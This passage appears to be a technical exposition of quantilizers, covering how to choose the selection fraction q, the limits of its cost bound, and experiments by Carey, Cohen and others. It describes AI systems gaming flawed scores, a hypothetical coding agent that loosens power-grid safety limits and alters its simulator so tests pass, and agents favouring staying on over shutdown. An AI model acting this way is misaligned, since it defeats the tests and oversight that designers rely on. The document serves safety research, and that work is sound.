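Halving q from 1 to 0.5 raises average utility by 25 points and the worst-case cost by 0.02. Halving it from 0.02 to 0.01 raises average utility by only half a point and the worst-case cost by 1. Average utility can't exceed 100, but 1/q grows without limit as q shrinks, so lowering q must eventually stop being worthwhile.

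### Finding the best q

Write T(q) for the top fraction's contribution to the average utility of γ, meaning the sum of γ(a) × U(a) over that fraction. The guaranteed value is then

(T(q) − k)/q.

This is a running average whose sum starts at −k. Adding a number to an average raises it only if the number is above the average. So the agent should go down the ranking, adding actions as long as the next one scores higher than the current guaranteed value.

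With the five actions A to E and k = 0.1, E alone gives a running average of (0.2 − 0.1)/0.02 = 5. D scores 6, so the agent adds it and the average rises to (0.68 − 0.1)/0.1 = 5.8. C scores only 4, so the agent stops at q = 0.1. With k = 1, the average starts at −40, and the agent adds every action except A, stopping at an average of 1.8. Both results match those from the game against the adversary.

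At the stopping point the threshold score t equals the guaranteed value. Setting t = (T(q) − k)/q and rearranging gives the rule for the best q:

E_γ[max{0, U − t}] = k.

At the best q, the threshold t is where the average excess of U over t, counting actions below t as zero, equals the cost budget. On a finite list, t usually falls between the scores of the last action included and the first one left out. The rule also means that, at the best q, the adversary can take away exactly the selected actions' average excess over t.

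### Uniform and exponential scores

If U is uniform between 0 and B, the top fraction q scores Bq/2 above the threshold on average. Averaged over all of γ, the excess is Bq²/2. Setting this equal to k gives

q = √(2k/B).

For B = 100 and k = 0.02, the best q is 0.02. The guaranteed value is then 98, as in the table, compared with 49.98 for imitation.

The other case is an exponential distribution with mean s, where the probability of scoring above x is e^(−x/s). Scores have no maximum here, though high ones are rare. An exponential distribution has the convenient property that the average excess over any threshold, among the actions that pass it, is always s. Averaged over γ the excess is therefore qs, and the rule gives

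q = k/s.

With s = 10 and k = 0.1, the best q is 0.01. The top 1% has an average utility of about 56 and the adversary can take away 10, so the guaranteed value is about 46, compared with 9.9 for imitation.

If k falls by a factor of 100, the best q falls by a factor of 10 in the uniform case and 100 in the exponential case. The worst-case expected cost k/q therefore falls by a factor of 10 in the uniform case but stays at s in the exponential case. With a long tail of high scores, the agent uses all of the extra safety to select harder, which raises its guaranteed value.

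*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar square-root rule for an agent that learns from rewards. Each state gives a reward between 0 and 1, but a small fraction f of the states are corrupt and may show a high reward when the true one is 0. The agent explores every state, picks one at random from those showing a reward of at least δ, and stays there. If at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states show such a reward, the best threshold is δ = 1 − √f, so the agent picks from roughly the top √f. With 0.1% of states corrupt, its reward is at most about 0.06 below the perfect reward of 1. The uniform rule with B = 1 and k = f would give √(2f) instead, because Everitt and colleagues count each sound state in the group as giving only the threshold reward, though most give more.

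Perhaps the simplest case is a task that either succeeds, with utility 1, or fails, with utility 0. Let p be the probability that an action drawn from γ succeeds. Lowering q below p raises the cost bound without adding utility, since every action in the top fraction already succeeds at q = p. For any k below p, the best q is p, and the guaranteed value is 1 − k/p. If people succeed one time in 50, q should be 0.02. If they succeed one time in a million, q has to be 0.000001, and the guaranteed value is positive only if k is below one in a million.

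A designer can use a larger q, and so get a tighter bound on expected cost, by choosing a task that ordinary behaviour often achieves. For example, the task of making one paperclip from materials already on the table, with no credit for extra paperclips, allows a much larger q than the task of making as many as possible.

### When imitation or maximizing is best

Imitation is best when the budget k is at least the average utility under γ minus the lowest score. For the five actions this difference is 2.48 − 1 = 1.48, so imitation was best with a budget of 2 but not with a budget of 1. The difference is 50 in the uniform example and 10 in the exponential one.

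The gap is small when utility is nearly flat. If all five actions scored between 5 and 5.1, with an average of 5.05, any k above 0.05 would make imitation the best policy. Selecting higher-scoring actions would gain so little that a modest hidden cost would outweigh the gain.

Maximizing is almost never best when k is positive. If the average utility under γ is finite, T(q) approaches zero as q does, but k stays fixed, so the guaranteed value (T(q) − k)/q falls without limit.

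The exception is a finite list whose top action has some probability under γ. Maximizing is best there if k is at most that probability multiplied by the action's lead over the runner-up. For the five actions this is 0.02 × (10 − 6) = 0.08. In the stock market example, the panic scheme led the best honest portfolio by $47 million. If the scheme has a base probability of one in 100,000, k can be at most $470 per choice. The panic's hidden cost could then be at most $47 million, which would leave the scheme no worse than the honest portfolio, but a real crash could cost more than that.

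### True value as q falls

The guaranteed value describes the worst case. Seeing what happens in a particular case requires an example where the true values are known. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Joshua Gans, 2026) gives one with three possible outputs of a language model.

| Output | Base probability | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
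| 2 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

The score is 60% true value and 40% a spurious feature. It is informative for ordinary outputs, since output 1 has both a higher score and a higher true value than output 2. But output 3, which has the lowest true value, gets the highest score because it has so much of the spurious feature.

Gans uses the example to show what happens under exponential reweighting. As the strength of the reweighting grows, the model produces output 3 nearly every time and true value falls to 0.4. A quantilizer goes through these stages:

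| q | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 0.621 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.624 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0.640 | 0.40 |

True value peaks at q = 0.51, where the agent has dropped output 2 entirely and output 3 is still rare. Below about q = 0.064, the quantilizer does worse than imitation. Someone watching only the score would miss this decline, because the score keeps rising as q shrinks. Between q = 0.5 and q = 0.02, the score rises by just 0.02 while true value falls by more than half. Exponential reweighting also raises true value at first, to a peak of about 0.86.

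In general, most actions have modest scores and low hidden costs. A smaller group has high scores and low costs, and a very small group has the highest scores and enormous costs. If q is too high, the agent mostly takes mediocre actions from the largest group, and if q is too low, it takes only actions from the costly group. With a good q, it mostly takes actions from the middle group and rarely from the costly one.

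In some cases, the only way to score high on the utility function U is to do harm. No choice of q helps then, and the designer needs a better U.

An alternative is to set the cut-off by score and let the agent choose among all actions within, say, 10% of the best. This lets in fewer mediocre actions but is more likely to leave only costly ones. In the stock market example, only the panic scheme comes within 10% of $50 million.

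Quantilizing can work well when the exploit scores only slightly better than honest play. In the boat race *CoastRunners*, driving in circles scored about 20% more than a winning strategy, so Everitt and colleagues expect that giving up about 20% of the score would let the agent choose among many ways of winning. Their test environment is a grid of 25 tiles. One tile shows a reward of 1 but is really worth 0, the goal tiles are worth 0.9, and the rest are worth 0.1. An ordinary learning agent gets stuck on the corrupt tile. An agent that picks uniformly at random among the tiles showing at least 0.8 averages 0.72 with four goal tiles, but only 0.45 with one. Their theorem guarantees an average of at least 0.64 at this threshold if a fifth of the tiles show at least 0.8, a condition met here only with four goal tiles.

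Two other works from 2026 also find that moderate optimization can beat both no optimization and full optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* calculates exact results for five outputs, two of which are rare, overrated and poor. True value is 0.31 with no selection, and best-of-N raises it to about 0.68 before lowering it towards 0.10 as N grows. A quantilizer would reach 0.79 on the same figures at q = 0.2, where its top fraction consists of the best output and the two overrated ones.

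Suppose a different score for the same outputs ranks the most common one highest, even though it is worthless. Best-of-N and exponential reweighting would then both make results worse from the start. Because that output has a base probability of 0.5, a quantilizer with any q up to 0.5 would choose it every time.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a more general result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They compare a highly capable agent that fully maximizes a score with a baseline, the best policy one could choose while knowing nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences. An example of the baseline is a robot running an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. Under assumptions that include the values of different outcomes being independent, the capable agent does worse than the baseline unless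 the score contains a vast amount of information about what the designer wants. They imagine a coding agent that runs a power grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

For any nonzero amount of information, some score containing that much beats the baseline at some strength of optimization, provided only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. The theorem doesn't cover every score or tell a designer how to find the right strength, and it uses a KL penalty rather than a cap on the probability ratio.

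Under exponential reweighting, true value at first changes at a rate equal to the covariance of score and true value under γ, so a little optimization helps whenever the two are positively correlated under γ. This condition holds for Gans's three outputs but fails for the score that favours the most common output. A quantilizer begins by dropping the lowest-scoring actions, which helps if their true value is below average.

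Carey tried several values of q on three simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. The agents imitated either all the human demonstrations or only the best 50%, 25%, 10% or 1%, as ranked by a flawed score. Carey compared them with reinforcement learners that maximized that score. The maximizers gamed the score in all three tasks, and every quantilizer had a better true result than they did. In the hopping-robot task, the 1% agent did substantially better than plain imitation, while larger fractions made little difference. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two tasks, driving a car out of a valley and playing video pinball.

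Lack of data is a likely reason. Carey had 901 recordings for the car and 380 for pinball, so the top 1% was about nine runs and four runs respectively. In pinball, even the flawed score showed no clear trend as q fell, which suggests the networks were failing to copy the selected runs. In theory, pinball should have been the most favourable task, because it was the only one of the three where the hidden part of the reward could never be positive and the guarantee applied.

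### q as bits of selection

A q-quantilizer applies log₂(1/q) bits of selection, which is about 5.6 bits at q = 0.02. Each additional bit halves q and so doubles the upper bound on expected cost.

The utility gained from one more bit of selection, which means halving q, depends on how the scores are distributed. In the uniform case, it halves the gap between the average utility and the maximum. In the exponential case with s = 10, it always adds 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9. If k = 0.1, going from q = 0.02 to 0.01 adds 5 to the worst-case cost, which is less than the 6.9 gained, so the bit is worth having. Halving q again adds 10 to the worst-case cost, which is more than the gain, so that bit is not worth having.

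A sceptic could conclude that a quantilizer is just a maximizer whose plan must fit into log₂(1/q) bits. Suppose γ favours plans with short descriptions, so that every n-bit plan has a base probability of at least 2^−(n+c) for some constant c. A quantilizer with q = 2^−(n+c) then scores at least as well as the n-bit maximizer, because the best n-bit plan has enough probability to fill the top q of γ by itself. Conversely, a maximizer can match a quantilizer by naming an entry in a long pseudorandom list of samples from γ. About one entry in 2^n is in the top 2^−n, so naming one takes about n bits plus a constant. If the two agents are equivalent, quantilizing only restricts a powerful agent's output, and safety researchers have generally not been reassured by such restrictions.

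The argument compares the agents only by their scores under U, but the case for quantilizers concerns cost, where the answer depends on γ. If γ depends only on the length of the description, the sceptic is largely right, because an n-bit maximizer never takes a plan more than 2^(n+c) times as often as γ does, and so has a cost guarantee of its own. The constant c still matters, since an overhead of 20 bits multiplies the limit by about a million.

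If γ is modelled on people, an action with a short description can still be rare. Suppose 10 bits are enough to specify setting off a panic, and people do this one time in 100,000. The 10-bit maximizer sets off a panic every time, while a quantilizer with 10 bits of selection does so at most about 1% of the time.

One could repair the equivalence by measuring the length of a plan in a code designed for γ, in which an action a takes log₂(1/γ(a)) bits. A maximizer limited to log₂(1/q) bits can then take only actions with a base probability of at least q, so it has the same cost guarantee as the quantilizer. But it gets less utility. With 3.32 bits, which corresponds to q = 0.1, it cannot choose D or E, and its best option is C, with a utility of 4, while the 0.1-quantilizer gets 6.8. On a continuum of actions, every single action takes infinitely many bits, so the restricted maximizer can't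 act at all, while the quantilizer still works. Bits are a good measure of how hard an agent selects, but the cost guarantee depends on how the agent spreads its probability, which bits do not determine.

### How well the designer has to know k

The rule for the best q depends on k, which designers rarely know. In the uniform example, scores run from 0 to 100, and k = 0.02 means that U overrates ordinary actions by at most 0.02 on average. This is a demanding assumption, because if just one action in 5,000 scored 100 and was worth nothing, that alone would bring the average to 0.02. To be 95% confident that such actions are rarer than that, the designer would need to draw about 15,000 samples from γ without finding one.

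A wrong estimate of k can do little or severe harm, depending on how the scores are distributed. The next table gives the guaranteed value when the designer chooses q using a wrong k. The true k is 0.02 in the uniform example and 0.1 in the exponential one.

| Designer's estimate of k | Uniform scores | Exponential scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times too low | 89.9 | −898 |
| 10 times too low | 96.5 | −20.9 |
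| Correct | 98.0 | 46.1 |
| 10 times too high | 96.5 | 32.0 |
| 100 times too high | 89.9 | 9.9 |

Setting q too low or too high does little harm when scores are uniform. But if they are exponential, an estimate that is too low does far more harm than one that is too high, which is a good reason to err towards a larger q.

Gans's example also tolerates a wide range of estimates for k. The score is too high only for output 3, by 0.24, so the average overestimate under γ is 0.0048. With this value, the rule gives q = 0.51, exactly where true value peaks, and any k from 0.0004 to 0.07 gives the same q. But a designer who measured the average absolute error would get 0.20, because the score is too low for the two common outputs, and would choose imitation.

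The statistical bounds from which Gillen would derive q tend to be loose. Gillen cites an upper bound of about 16% on a digit classifier's error, when the estimated true error is 1.8%. If k were nine times too high for the same reason, the guaranteed value in the exponential example would fall from 46 to about 33. That loss seems acceptable, provided the bound is valid for the rare, large errors that matter most.

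A reader of Gillen's post worried that people will always be tempted to let the agent optimize slightly harder, because each step adds a little utility and does little visible damage until one goes too far. Gillen replied that a q derived from a bound should at least be somewhat less tempting to adjust than one picked by hand.

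## What the guarantee assumes and where it fails

Any rule for choosing q relies on the cost bound, which assumes that the unknown cost is never negative, meaning that U may overrate an action but never underrate it. Carey analyzes the case where U can be wrong in both directions.

Let h(a) be the hidden effect of action a, which U misses, so that the action's true utility is V(a) = U(a) + h(a). The hidden effect is a harm when h(a) is negative and a benefit when it is positive. Carey assumes that people's behaviour is adequate on average, meaning that E_γ[h] ≥ −k, and looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed value.

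### Hidden effects that can be good

Suppose that no hidden benefit exceeds b, the case in which a quantilizer's guaranteed value falls by b(1 − q)/q. The reason is that b − h(a) is never negative, so it qualifies as a cost, and its average under γ is at most b + k. By the basic theorem, its average under a q-quantilizer is at most (b + k)/q. Rearranging gives

E_Q[h] ≥ −k/q − b(1 − q)/q.

The last term is the price of dropping actions whose hidden benefits made up for harms elsewhere.

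The designer in effect plays the earlier game with a budget of k + b instead of k, so a quantilizer still has the best guarantee, but it should select less strictly. With the five actions A to E and k = 0.1, the best q is 0.1 if b is 0.1. If b is 1, the best q is 0.6, which guarantees 2.63, only slightly more than the 2.38 that imitation guarantees for every b. Once b reaches 1.38, no policy can guarantee more than imitation.

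The result changes if hidden benefits can be of any size but no hidden harm exceeds some limit L. With L = 5 and k = 0.1, the maximizer takes E and loses at most 5, so it guarantees 5. The 0.1-quantilizer takes only D and E. An adversary can put a harm of 5 on both of them and a benefit of 1 on A, which people take 40% of the time. The average hidden effect under γ is −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1, as the assumption allows, and the quantilizer gets only 6.8 − 5 = 1.8. Imitation guarantees more than this, and maximizing guarantees the most. If L is 9, the maximizer guarantees 1 and the quantilizer −2.2, so imitation is best.

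Carey proves that no policy can beat the better of these two extremes. Let λ be the lowest probability ratio P(a)/γ(a) among the actions that γ can take. Then P is a mixture that follows γ with probability λ and otherwise follows some other policy, which never takes the action with the lowest ratio. The adversary puts a harm of L on every action except that neglected one, and gives the neglected one a benefit just large enough to bring the average under γ to −k. The policy's expected true utility is then at most

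λ × (E_γ[U] − k) + (1 − λ) × (max U − L).

This is a weighted average of what imitation guarantees and what maximizing guarantees, so it cannot exceed the larger of them.

The quantilizer loses its advantage here because the adversary can mask harms with benefits that only people receive, not because of the limit on harms. If L is 5 and there are no hidden benefits, the 0.1-quantilizer still guarantees 5.8, while the maximizer guarantees 5.

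If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. The proof is short. A policy P that differs from γ must take some action x more often than γ does and some action y less often. Let

h(x) = −m/γ(x), h(y) = m/γ(y), and h(a) = 0 for every other action.

Under γ, the harm and the benefit cancel exactly, so the average is 0. Under P, the average is

−m × (P(x)/γ(x) − P(y)/γ(y)).

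The first ratio is above 1 and the second is below 1, so the bracket is positive, and a large enough m makes the loss as large as one likes. (If γ never takes x, the adversary can simply put an unlimited harm on x.)

Even a tiny departure from γ can make the average outcome worse. A 0.99-quantilizer differs from people only in taking A slightly less often and the other actions slightly more often. If E does 50,000 of harm and A brings 2,500 of benefit, people average zero, while the 0.99-quantilizer loses about 25 on average. The example is contrived, but these theorems give a designer who believes that U may miss arbitrarily large benefits no reason to choose any q below 1.

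### Side effects that cancel

Taylor's own definition of cost avoids this problem, at least formally. It counts only shortfalls compared with doing nothing, so the bound holds however large an action's benefits are. But the bound is useful only if the base distribution's expected cost is small, and Taylor worried that this cost might be large even for ordinary behaviour.

Everyday actions can have enormous long-term consequences. Leaving home a minute late might change who meets whom and make the world much better or much worse a century later. Suppose that, counting all such effects, half of ordinary actions improve the world by a million units of utility and half make it worse by a million. The average effect is zero, but Taylor's cost counts only the harmful half, so its average under γ is 500,000, and a bound of 10 times that gives no reassurance.

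In this example the quantilizer may well do no harm. If U's ranking is unrelated to the remote effects, good and bad effects still balance within the top tenth. But the ranking might favour the harmful half, even slightly, and then the good effects would no longer fully cancel the bad ones. If 51% of the top tenth is harmful, the average effect is −20,000, a loss that could easily outweigh anything the agent gains in U.

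The size of the problem depends on how well anyone can predict an action's remote effects. Taylor defines cost by expected utility, so the cost disappears for a forecaster who has no idea which way those effects will go, because the expected effect of each action is then zero. Taylor had in mind a superintelligent agent that might be able to predict them. MIRI accordingly says that Taylor's paper shows quantilizers behaving poorly in some situations, including those where ordinary actions have very high or very low expected utility.

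Imitation has the best guarantee however the designer counts the effects. If benefits can offset harms, k is close to zero, but hidden effects can be huge in both directions, which is nearly Carey's unlimited case. If only harms count, k is 500,000, and no plausible gain in U justifies a larger multiple of that.

A designer could require low impact only within a chosen domain, an approach MIRI calls "targeted-impact" quantilization. For a trading agent, the designer might count only harm to the market, where ordinary trades do little damage. The bound would then be informative again, but it would not cover harm outside the market.

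### More than one choice

The theorem covers a single choice, and applying it to each choice in a series gives a much weaker guarantee for the series. In Taylor's example, an agent plays two games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and gains that much utility, and the base distribution γ is uniform. If the agent quantilizes each game separately with q = 12.5%, it names two numbers between 0.875 and 1. Drawing both numbers from γ would produce such a pair one time in 64. If all the unknown cost falls on these pairs, the agent's expected cost is 64 times the base distribution's.

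The agent could instead treat the pair of numbers as one action and quantilize over pairs. The top 12.5% of pairs are those that add up to at least 1.5. This agent names two numbers above 0.875 one time in eight, so its expected cost is eight times the base distribution's. It also gets less utility, with an expected total of 1.67 instead of 1.875. If a factor of 64 is acceptable, quantilizing over pairs with q = 1/64 gives an expected total of 1.882, which is still slightly better than quantilizing each game separately.

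The difference grows quickly with the number of choices. The table compares three agents over 100 rounds of the same game.

| Agent | Average number named | Largest possible multiple of the base cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizes each round, q = 0.1 | 0.95 | 10^100 |
| Quantilizes each round, q = 0.977 | 0.51 | 10 |
| Quantilizes the whole series, q = 0.1 | 0.55 | 10 |

To keep the overall factor at 10, the agent has to give up almost all the benefit of selecting, because that factor allows only 3.3 bits of selection in total, spread over 100 rounds.

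The larger factors matter when harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose a trading agent decides each minute whether to sell a large block of shares, people sell one time in ten, and six sales in a row cause a crash. If people decide independently each minute, they cause a crash in a given six minutes one time in a million. If selling ranks first under U, a 0.1-quantilizer that decides minute by minute sells every time. Each sale is then ten times as likely as it is with people, which makes the crash a million times as likely.

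The original guarantee returns if costs are additive, meaning that the cost of a series is the sum of separate costs for each choice:

c(a₁, a₂) = c′(a₁) + c′(a₂).

Quantilizing each choice separately multiplies each expected cost on the right, and therefore their sum, by at most 1/q. The same is true for any number of choices if their costs add up, as with brokerage fees but not a market crash.

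Taylor gives an extreme example of the danger of assuming additivity. An agent buys or sells one share every minute, and people in its position would buy half of the time and sell the other half. Unknown to anyone, another computer writes a 0 for every purchase and a 1 for every sale, and after a million trades it runs the resulting file as a program. A policy could choose its trades so that the file contains a hostile AI. No single trade would be more than twice as likely as under γ, so under the additive assumption the policy's expected cost would seem to be at most twice that of people trading. Quantilizing each trade separately would not produce such a sequence, since nothing in the value of an individual trade favours it. But the additive assumption does not itself rule the policy out, and Taylor left open what weaker condition would.

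Kosoy extended the additive case to agents whose choices affect the situations they face later. The unknown cost is a penalty for being in certain situations, and the cap limits the share of time the agent spends in each situation relative to a reference policy. The best policy is no longer a simple top fraction, but a computer can still find it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The description of a situation has to include everything the penalty depends on. In the example with the hidden computer, it would have to include the whole file, which would make the number of possible situations astronomically large.

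A user can also turn one choice into many without intending to. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 from γ does anything useful, and that one useful plan in 100 ends in catastrophe. A single draw ends in catastrophe one time in 100,000. If the user discards useless plans and redraws until a useful one appears, the probability of catastrophe is 1%. Discarding plans is another round of selection, so the designer should include it in q. If a fraction f of a quantilizer's plans are useful, the effective value of q is q × f.

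### Errors in the base distribution

The agent usually cannot sample from the trusted distribution γ itself. It samples from a learned approximation, which one can write as γ̂, and the cap on its probabilities is relative to that approximation, so Q(a) ≤ γ̂(a)/q. Let r be the largest value of γ̂(a)/γ(a) over all actions. Then Q(a) ≤ r × γ(a)/q, and multiplying by the cost and summing as before gives

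E_Q[c] ≤ (r/q) × E_γ[c].

The bound gets weaker when the approximation makes an action more likely than it is under the trusted distribution γ. If people do something one time in a million and the approximation does it one time in 1,000, then r is at least 1,000, and a 0.1-quantilizer could have 10,000 times the expected cost of γ. Making an action too unlikely, or leaving it out entirely, may reduce the agent's utility but does not by itself raise r or weaken the bound.

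The same arithmetic applies if the agent samples correctly but the designer underestimates how often people cause harm. Suppose the designer believes that ordinary plans cause a crash one time in a million, while the true figure is one in 10,000. The designer would expect a 0.01-quantilizer to cause a crash at most one time in 10,000, but the actual limit is one in 100.

Training a model to predict people does little to prevent the dangerous error of giving a little probability to actions people never take. The usual training objective aims for a small KL(γ‖γ̂), which heavily penalizes giving too little probability to things people do but hardly penalizes this error. A model that copies people perfectly 99% of the time, and otherwise outputs actions people never take, has a divergence of only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. But if those actions all rank highest under U, a 0.01-quantilizer that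 uses this model as its base distribution will select only from them.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that even an ideal imitator would make this kind of error. Their imitator gives some weight to every computer program that could have produced the demonstrations, and more to shorter programs. For each program that predicts people well, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then maximizes U. Both programs fit the demonstrations equally well, so if the second is 20 bits longer, it keeps about a millionth of the first one's weight, however many demonstrations there are. After the event, the imitator therefore gives maximizing a probability of at least about one in a million, even if people would never do it.

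Cohen and colleagues proved their theorem for agents with a limit on KL divergence, but the argument seems to apply to quantilizers too. If maximizing behaviour has a probability of one in a million under the imitator and ranks highest under U, it makes up the entire top fraction from which a quantilizer with q = 0.000001 samples. A larger q gives some protection, but more data doesn't remove the problem, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

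Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained agents to play a teacher talking to a student, with a reward for how positive the student's replies sounded, and limited the agents' KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The agents learned to say nothing for much of the conversation, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing, so the original model probably gives this behaviour far too much probability. In paired comparisons, GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better than the 10-nat agents' about 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agents' about 89% of the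 time.

The trained agent found a simple behaviour whose probability its base model seems to overestimate, which is the error that makes r large. However, this was not a test of quantilizing, and the harm was trivial.

Cohen and colleagues propose fixing this with an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any sufficiently plausible model of the demonstrators. If the true model is among the plausible ones, this estimate never exceeds the true probability. For a quantilizer, r would then be at most 1, so the original bound of 1/q would hold again.

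These lowest probabilities add up to less than 1 whenever the models disagree. With the remaining probability, an agent could ask a person for help. For example, if they add up to 0.04 in some unfamiliar situation, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could multiply each by 10, act 40% of the time and ask for help the other 60%. An earlier result by Cohen and two co-authors implies that, for the imitator itself, requests for help become rare over time. The main obstacle was that nobody had a practical way to compute such an imitator when the paper appeared. The obvious substitute is an ensemble of several trained models, but Cohen and colleagues were reluctant to recommend it for situations where a catastrophe is possible, since all the models might share the same blind spot.

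### Power-seeking under a uniform base

An agent that samples perfectly from its base distribution can still be dangerous if the distribution is a poor choice. For example, a uniform distribution over outcomes gives the same probability to every outcome the agent can bring about, including those no person would choose.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem concerns two sets of outcomes, the larger of which contains n copies of the smaller. This roughly means that there are n separate ways to swap the smaller set's outcomes with outcomes in the larger set. A utility function's values can be reassigned among the outcomes in different ways. Under some reassignments, a quantilizer with a uniform base is more likely to choose from the larger set, and under others from the smaller one. They prove that, for any utility function, the first kind of reassignment is at least n times as common as the second.

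In the Pac-Man example, survival leads to two endings and the ghost to one, so n is 2. This matches the result at q = 1/3, where Pac-Man survives in four of the six rankings and dies in the other two. At q = 2/3, the quantilizer picks at random between the top two endings. Pac-Man then survives for certain in two rankings and with probability 1/2 in the other four, so survival is never less likely than death. At q = 1, the quantilizer ignores U and Pac-Man survives with probability 2/3.

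In the last case, the agent is not optimizing anything. It usually survives because more of the possible outcomes involve survival. If an agent could reach one outcome by accepting shutdown and 1,000 by staying on, a uniform base distribution over those outcomes would give staying on a probability of 99.9%. No choice of q could undo that, since the quantilizer's guarantee is only relative to the base.

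The proof relies on the outcomes being interchangeable. Under a uniform base, swapping the utilities of two outcomes also swaps their probabilities of being chosen. This fails if γ depends on what the outcomes are. If people resist shutdown in only 1% of ordinary plans, a 0.1-quantilizer based on their behaviour would resist at most 10% of the time, no matter how many outcomes resistance makes available or what U rewards.

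The theorem also counts every reassignment of utilities equally, but designers do not assign utilities to outcomes at random. It gives a reason to avoid a uniform base but does not estimate how likely any actual agent is to seek power.

### Experiments

In 2019 experiments, Carey tested quantilizers on tasks where these assumptions only partly hold. The maximizer gamed the flawed score in a different way in each task.

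| Task | Human recordings | Flawed score | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car out of a valley | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish |
| Hopping robot | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

The quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three tasks, but only the q = 0.01 quantilizer in the hopping robot task clearly improved on imitation. This improvement was not guaranteed, because the hidden effects in that task had no limit in either direction. The result is weak evidence that a quantilizer can be useful without a guarantee, since the real hidden effects in a task are rarely the worst possible.

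Carey mentions that Mishra and colleagues independently developed a form of quantilizing in 2017. They used it to plan actions in a learned model of an environment, where a plan can score well by exploiting the model's mistakes.

Later experiments have mostly tested variants of best-of-N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* includes a toy problem with a known true reward. In that problem, a tuning procedure stopped both ordinary and soft best-of-N exactly where further selection would have begun to lower the true reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tests a different safeguard on grade-school math problems, sampling up to 512 answers per problem from a small Llama model. It combines each answer's score with a penalty for unfamiliar answers, based on how badly a trained network predicts them. A penalty weight of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 kept most of the benefit of extra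 samples while reducing reward hacking, and for most batch sizes this worked better than using the score or the penalty alone.

A penalty for unfamiliar answers has much the same purpose as a base distribution, which is to keep the agent near cases where its score is reliable. But wrong answers to mathematics problems are common and easy to check, whereas the cost bound matters most for harms too rare to show up in a few hundred samples.
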